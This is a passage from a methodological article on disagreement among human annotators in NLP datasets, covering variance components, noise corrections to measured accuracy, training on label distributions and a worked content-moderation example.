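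The offensiveness result fits Maurer and colleagues' finding that no demographic difference in these ratings remained significant once their model included annotator intercepts. Ivey and colleagues suggest that people disagreed for reasons unrelated to these groups, such as different views on whether friendly swearing is offensive.

The politeness result is promising but doesn't isolate the effect of the groups. The models trained on majority vote and MACE made one prediction for everyone, while the model trained on NUTMEG's labels made one for each group and learned from several labels per item. Training on several labels might help a model predict how people disagree even if the groups were meaningless. Repeating the experiment with annotators randomly assigned to groups of the same sizes would show how much of the gain depends on age, education or gender.

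### What a second key may represent

The groups a model discovers can consist of annotators who share a shortcut. In the state-capital studies, the city in each question was always the largest in its state. People who assume that the largest city is the capital would answer "true" every time and agree with each other perfectly. A multiple-consensus model could give them their own answer key, although Philadelphia is not the capital of Pennsylvania on any reading of the question. Annotators who had the same faulty training would produce the same pattern of agreement.

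McCoy and Prelec address shared mistakes by also asking people to predict how others will answer. Someone who knows that Pennsylvania's capital is Harrisburg may expect many others to say Philadelphia, while people who think it is Philadelphia have less reason to expect disagreement. The correct answer therefore tends to get more votes than people predicted. Because this method assumes that a correct answer exists, it can expose a shortcut on a factual task but can't determine whether there is one correct answer or several about what is offensive.

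Two keys can also come from one scale applied at two levels of severity. Suppose half the annotators call the worst 50 percent of comments offensive and the other half call only the worst 25 percent offensive. Their keys differ on a quarter of the comments, which gives a ratio of exactly 3. But all the disagreements go in the same direction, so a Rasch model can explain them with one ordering of the comments. If the groups instead read comments differently, each should find some comments offensive that the other accepts.

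Groups supplied in advance have the opposite weakness, because annotators may divide by a characteristic the project never recorded. Cucco and colleagues' ten annotators split over politically charged language, and a comparison by age or gender might not have revealed that split. Ivey and colleagues note that NUTMEG could instead use groups discovered from the labels, but they did not test this.

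### Comparing the models on held-out labels

Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, propose judging an answer key by how well it predicts people's responses instead of by eigenvalues. An analyst can use the same idea to compare one key with several, provided the models are tested on held-out labels, because adding keys nearly always improves the fit to the labels used for estimation.

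The analyst hides a random tenth of the labels, fits both models to the rest and records the probability that each model gives to every hidden label. Repeating this ten times, with a different tenth each time, covers all the labels. Because labels are hidden individually, the analyst can still estimate an annotator's group and competence from that annotator's other labels, and an item's key from the other labels on that item.

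The two groups of three show where the difference comes from. With a corrected agreement of 0.6 within groups, each annotator matches their own group's key about 89 percent of the time. Suppose the analyst hides one annotator's label for a comment. The other two members of that group said "yes", and all three members of the other group said "no". For simplicity, both models use the same accuracy, and the two-key model treats the keys as unrelated.

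| Labels from the other five annotators | Probability of a hidden "yes" with one key | With two keys |
|---|---|---|
| Own group yes, yes; other group no, no, no | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| All five yes | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The two-key model does much better on comments that divide the groups. It does slightly worse on comments where everyone agrees, because it learns less from the other group. To compare the models, the analyst adds up the logarithms of the probabilities each one gave to the actual labels, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and prefers the model with the higher total. If the groups rarely differ, the small losses can outweigh the gains.

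For a fair comparison, the models should differ only in the number of keys. The one-key model should therefore include annotators' tendencies to favour one label, as Dawid and Skene's tables do, or their severity if the labels form a scale. Otherwise a second key may improve predictions only by absorbing annotator bias. If the groups were discovered from the labels, the analyst has to form them again each time some labels are hidden, without using those labels. If the groups were given, the analyst should also shuffle the group names among annotators and refit the model many times. The model should predict the hidden labels better with the real groups than with nearly all of the shuffled ones.

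One person's labels are not independent, so the analyst should first average the difference between the models for each annotator, then calculate the standard error across annotators. With six annotators, even a large advantage is uncertain.

If discovered groups predict labels better than a single answer key does, but groups based on age or gender do not, the annotators probably divide along some other line. The analyst can look for it by reading the items on which the groups' keys differ. If a group's members get items with known answers wrong in the same way, they are more likely to be using the same shortcut than to share a point of view.

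If no version with several answer keys outperforms the version with one, annotators may still have their own views of the correct answers that don't fall into lasting groups. Repeated labels can help detect these individual views.

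## Using the result in guidelines, training data and evaluation

Once a project knows which components are large, it can decide what to change. Chew and colleagues list remedies for each source of error and note that some of them reverse with the regime. This table adapts their list and adds interpretive difference:

| Large component | Under a shared truth | Under individual truths |
|---|---|---|
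| Item difficulty | Add context, clarify the guidelines or set the item aside | Keep the spread of labels and train on it |
| Annotator bias | Retrain annotators, or correct or reweight their labels | Keep the differences and recruit more widely |
| Situational noise | Shorten sessions, shuffle items, collect more labels | The same |
| Interpretive difference | Settle the question with a rule | Predict annotators or groups separately |

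Only the remedy for situational noise is the same in both columns, because a lapse makes a label inaccurate whether the label is meant to record the annotator's own view or a shared truth. Chew and colleagues cite earlier studies for their remedies but give no effect sizes.

### Changing items and guidelines

*Judgment Sieve* (2023) reports a test of matching the remedy to the cause of variation in labels. Crowdworkers judged the toxicity of 50 Wikipedia comments by marking the range of ratings they found acceptable. A wide range meant a worker was unsure, and ranges that barely overlapped meant workers disagreed. New workers then rated the same comments either with the preceding comment shown as context or with guidelines that other workers had written after discussing their disagreements. For the 10 percent of comments with the widest ranges, context narrowed the ranges by 25.7 percent.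 For the 10 percent with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2 percent. Across all 50 comments, the guidelines had no significant effect.

Each tenth contains only five comments, and the researchers picked them for their extreme scores, which tend to fall on a second measurement even if nothing changes. This drop probably doesn't explain the whole result, since the mismatched remedy produced no significant reduction on the same comments. A project that repeats the test should also have some workers rate the comments again without any remedy.

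Larger gains are possible when the first guidelines are poor. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes training annotators to find arguments with an unstated part. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.018 on the first practice set to 0.454 on the third as the researchers refined the guidelines. The annotators were also gaining practice, so the refined guidelines may not explain the whole increase.

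Guidelines can also raise agreement without improving the labels, as Aroyo and Welty warned. For example, one of the crowdworkers' new guidelines was that statements about policies, as opposed to people, are not toxic, but people can reasonably disagree about that. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell a case in which researchers pursued high agreement on violence in television and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

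Many projects use disagreements only to fix individual labels. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) counts 12 hate-speech datasets whose makers met only to resolve disputed labels, and 10 whose makers used meetings to refine the guidelines. Better guidelines also help with comments that nobody has labelled yet.

### Retraining, reweighting or removing annotators

In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator marked 66.7 percent of items as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0 and 24.7 percent. The team discussed the disagreements, adjudicated them and revised the guidelines. That is the right response if the newcomer misunderstood the task. If the newcomer recognised stigma that the others missed, the team should recruit more people like the newcomer before settling on a rule.

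The evidence for reweighting is stronger where a shared truth exists, since Dawid and Skene's model usually beat the majority vote in Wullschleger and colleagues' tests. Removing annotators is riskier. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common ways of finding bad annotators from their labels alone. They used two datasets whose makers had already identified low-quality annotators by other means, such as attention checks. In DICES, where 19 of the 123 annotators had been identified as low-quality, two of the methods did better than removing nobody, but only when they removed few people, and they did best when they removed 2 to 4 percent of annotators. In the other dataset, a survey of 207 crowdworkers, no method did better than removing nobody.

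The methods failed because they flag people who disagree or answer erratically. Most of the bad annotators gave answers much like everyone else's, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always picks the most common label agrees with the others fairly often, so these methods can keep that person and remove a careful dissenter. Removing the dissenter may do little harm when each item has one correct answer, but on a subjective task it discards the variation the project was meant to measure. Control items and response times are safer grounds for removal because they don't depend on agreement with the majority.

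### Reducing lapses

There is little evidence for giving annotators breaks. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds and small chunks of work but do not measure their effect. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, one annotator's lapses clustered towards the end of each set. The researchers suspected overload and left this person out of the final round of labelling. With shorter sets, they might have been able to keep the annotator, because the timing of the lapses suggests situational noise more than a fixed lack of ability.

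A project can test this with its own data if each annotator sees the items in a different random order. Otherwise, items that always come last will look difficult because the annotators are tired.

### What noise does to a measured score

Lapses in a test set also make classifiers look worse than they are. Suppose random lapses flip 15 percent of the yes-or-no reference labels, and a classifier is right 95 percent of the time. It matches the reference label when it is right and the label is intact, or when it is wrong and the label is flipped too:

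$$0.95 \times 0.85 + 0.05 \times 0.15 = 0.815$$

The classifier scores 81.5 percent, and even a perfect one would score only 85. If $m$ is the measured accuracy and $p$ is the flip probability, the true accuracy is

$$\frac{m-p}{1-2p}$$

which turns 0.815 back into 0.95. Gordon and colleagues' correction of toxicity scores rests on the same logic.

Noise also shrinks the gap between classifiers. If a second classifier is right 93 percent of the time, it scores 80.1, so a real gap of 2 points becomes 1.4. Detecting the smaller gap takes about twice as many test items ($1/0.7^2$), even when both classifiers label the same ones. Taking a majority vote over several annotators helps if they would all give the same label apart from lapses:

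| Labels per item | Wrong reference labels | Score of the 95 percent classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 81.5% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 89.5% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 92.6% |

The correction assumes that label flips are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. If annotators flip labels more often on items the classifier gets wrong, the corrected score is too high. Suppose the flip rate is 40 percent on those items and 15 percent overall. A classifier with a true accuracy of 95 percent then scores 84 percent, and the formula gives a corrected score of 98.6 percent.

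Annotator bias breaks this assumption. Suppose the reference annotators consistently mark friendly swearing as abuse, which makes 15 percent of their labels wrong. A classifier trained on labels from the same people can learn to do the same. It may then score 100 percent although it is right only 85 percent of the time, and the formula would give an impossible accuracy of 121 percent. If a classifier scores 81.5 percent against the same labels, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 66.5 to 96.5 percent, depending on how often it shares the annotators' mistakes. Repeated labels can't reveal mistakes that annotators make consistently, so the project needs outside answers for a random sample of items to count how often the classifier and the annotators are wrong together.

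### Training on consensus, distributions or individual annotators

A project that keeps its annotators' disagreements can train a classifier to predict the share of annotators who choose each label. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared this with training on the majority label. They tuned the settings separately for each method but otherwise kept the training procedure the same. A lower KL divergence means that the predictions match the annotators' shares more closely.

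| Dataset | Accuracy, consensus | Accuracy, distribution | KL, consensus | KL, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN politeness | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Ambiguous photographs | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Training on label distributions clearly improved accuracy only on ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32 percent, but that is the figure for the photographs alone. The three reductions in their results are 13, 16 and 32 percent, which average 20 percent. Some reduction is expected, because training on distributions minimises KL divergence.

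The distribution of annotators' labels usually reflects both legitimate disagreement and noise. Some researchers argue that this distribution is the correct target when annotators legitimately disagree, but a classifier trained on it also learns the noise. If every annotator considers a comment abusive but each mislabels it 15 percent of the time, the labels will split about 85 to 15, and the classifier will learn a disagreement that doesn't exist.

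*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison of 14 training methods on six datasets. Two simple methods did best: training on the distribution of labels, and treating every annotator's label as a separate example. Each clearly beat training on the majority vote in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and score. Training on the distribution won 50 of 52 comparisons on scores that take account of the distribution, but 18 of 26 on scores that compare predictions with a single label per item. Training on the majority vote therefore remains a reasonable choice when the product needs one answer and users will judge it by that answer.

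The benefit also depends on the items. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), training on label distributions added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points of accuracy on hard and ambiguous images, on top of the gain from correcting the majority label.

A more ambitious approach is to predict each annotator's label and then combine the predictions. Kurniawan and colleagues' two versions of this method ranked fourth and fifth among the 13 alternatives to majority vote. In the competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe, however, the three systems that best predicted label distributions all built them from predictions for individual annotators. The systems differed in many other ways, so we can't tell how much of their success came from predicting individual annotators.

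The gains in the competition were also uneven. On a dataset of ironic replies, the best system predicted individual labels with an error rate of 0.289, compared with 0.316 for always guessing the most common label. On a sarcasm dataset, the best system cut the average error by about a third, from 0.239 to 0.156. The organisers suggest that the irony task was hard because the dataset had many annotators (506), but the sarcasm dataset had more (872), with fewer labels from each. The sarcasm labels were ratings from 1 to 6, so systems may have improved by learning how each person used the scale, which is annotator bias more than interpretive difference. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in training, so these results don't show how well the systems would predict labels from new annotators.

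For group-specific targets, the winning team found that examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped a lot, while demographic information barely helped. NUTMEG's group labels improved predictions for politeness but not for offensiveness.

The score should match what the classifier is meant to predict. For classifiers that predict the share of annotators choosing each label, Kurniawan and colleagues propose soft accuracy, the overlap between the predicted and actual shares. If annotators split 50–50 and a classifier predicts 20–80, the overlap is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. But soft accuracy also depends on the number of labels per item, so scores from datasets that differ in this number are not comparable. On comments that divide the population evenly, a classifier that correctly predicts 50–50 would average only 0.81 with five labels per comment, because five labels can never split evenly. With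 100 labels per comment, it would average 0.96.

### A moderation project from start to finish

An invented forum team wants a classifier that hides abusive comments. In a pilot, 30 annotators label the same 100 comments as abusive or not. Two weeks later, each labels 20 of them again, mixed with 80 new ones. The order is random both times, and half of the labels are "abusive". The team finds these shares of variance on the scale of zeros and ones:

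| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Items | 30% |
| Annotator bias | 5% |
| Interpretive difference | 14% |
| Situational noise | 51% |

Annotators changed 25.5 percent of their repeated labels, which implies a flip probability of 15 percent. The team first looks for an easy way to reduce it. Annotators changed 18 percent of their labels on comments that appeared in the first half of the session both times, and 32 percent on comments that appeared in the second half both times. The flip probabilities are therefore 10 and 20 percent. If a break restores attention, halving the length of each session will reduce the overall flip probability to about 10 percent with the same number of labels.

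The team next considers paying for a full second round of labels. In units of the variance shares, the error variance of one label is 5 + 14 + 51 = 70. Averaging two labels from the same person halves only the noise, which reduces the error variance to 44.5. Averaging labels from two people halves all three terms and reduces it to 35. A second person is therefore better value, and the team has annotators repeat only a small sample of their own labels to monitor lapses.

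Whether to buy more labels per comment or more comments depends on the training target. Even without lapses, two annotators would disagree on about one comment in five. The team wants to hide a comment if at least 30 percent of members would find it abusive. It therefore trains on each comment's distribution of labels, because a consensus label would be the same for a comment that 40 percent of members find abusive as for one that nobody does. With a flip probability of 10 percent from the remaining lapses, a comment that 30 percent of people consider abusive will receive 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 34 percent "abusive" labels, so the team uses that figure as the classifier's cutoff.

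Learning a distribution does not require many labels per comment. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that drawing one annotator's label at random for each pass through the data has the same expected training objective as using the full distribution. The training steps are noisier, especially where annotators disagree. By similar reasoning, a classifier trained on thousands of comments with one label each can learn that about a third of people object to a certain kind of remark. The team therefore spends its money on new comments and assigns each to one random annotator. A flexible model might memorise the single labels instead, so the team checks its predictions against the 30 labels on each pilot comment. If the predictions fit badly, the team will buy more labels per comment.

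Hiring more people from the same source would add little, because the general leanings of 30 annotators shift the overall rate of "abusive" labels by only about 2 percentage points. Recruiting from parts of the forum that the first 30 don't represent would add more.

If the team instead wanted to remove comments that contain phone numbers, almost every decision would change. Each comment would have one right answer, so the team would train the model on consensus labels, collect several labels for each test comment and retrain any annotator who kept missing the numbers.

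### Whose reading to follow

The variance shares don't justify the 30 percent cutoff. Suppose a comment contains an insult that only the group it targets recognises, and this group makes up 5 percent of members. A classifier that predicts the distribution perfectly will leave the comment up. The team could lower the cutoff or give the group's own labels more weight, but it has to justify that choice on other grounds. Xu and Jurgens note that most fairness evaluations in this field measure differences between groups without settling what a fair outcome would be. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* that training on label variation instead of majority votes made models fairer in some configurations, so it does not guarantee fairness.

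Kraus and Kroll relied on the judgment of a product's expected users to choose between two classifiers meant to keep controversial questions away from a company's chatbot. Out of 7,795 questions, one classifier flagged 988 that the other let through. The researchers showed 50 of these to 80 people who resembled the expected users, and most of the judgments were that the questions called for subjective or value-based answers. They therefore picked the stricter classifier. But they had not asked the participants whether the chatbot should refuse such questions, and someone can consider a question a matter of opinion and still want an answer.

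### What a dataset's documentation should report

The datasets in Leonardelli and colleagues' competition share a useful format. It includes every annotator's label and identifier alongside the single label and the distribution, and a separate file gives the annotators' ages and genders. It has no standard field for when or in what order people labelled the items, which an analyst needs to study lapses. Full documentation would cover:

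| What to report | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Every label, with item and annotator identifiers | Estimating item and annotator variances |
| The time, session and position of each label, and any repeats | Measuring lapses and drift |
| How the project chose items and assigned them to annotators | Judging which components the design can separate |
| Who the annotators were and how the project recruited them | Judging whose views the labels represent |
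| The full guidelines, with the dates of any changes | Separating changes in the task from changes in people |
| The definition of an error and the rule for the consensus label | Recoding the labels under another definition |
| Variance components, with their scale and intervals | Comparing datasets and planning new ones |

Readers need the guidelines themselves, not just a short description of the task. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which assesses how papers report human annotation, counts guidelines as available only if readers can consult them in full. It also treats annotation rounds with different guidelines or annotators as separate experiments.

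Projects should also keep the labels of annotators they remove and record the reason for each removal. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their study of filtering, but only two were still available and included both several labels per item and the answers of known bad annotators. Without those answers, nobody can check whether a filter removed careless people or people with an unpopular view.
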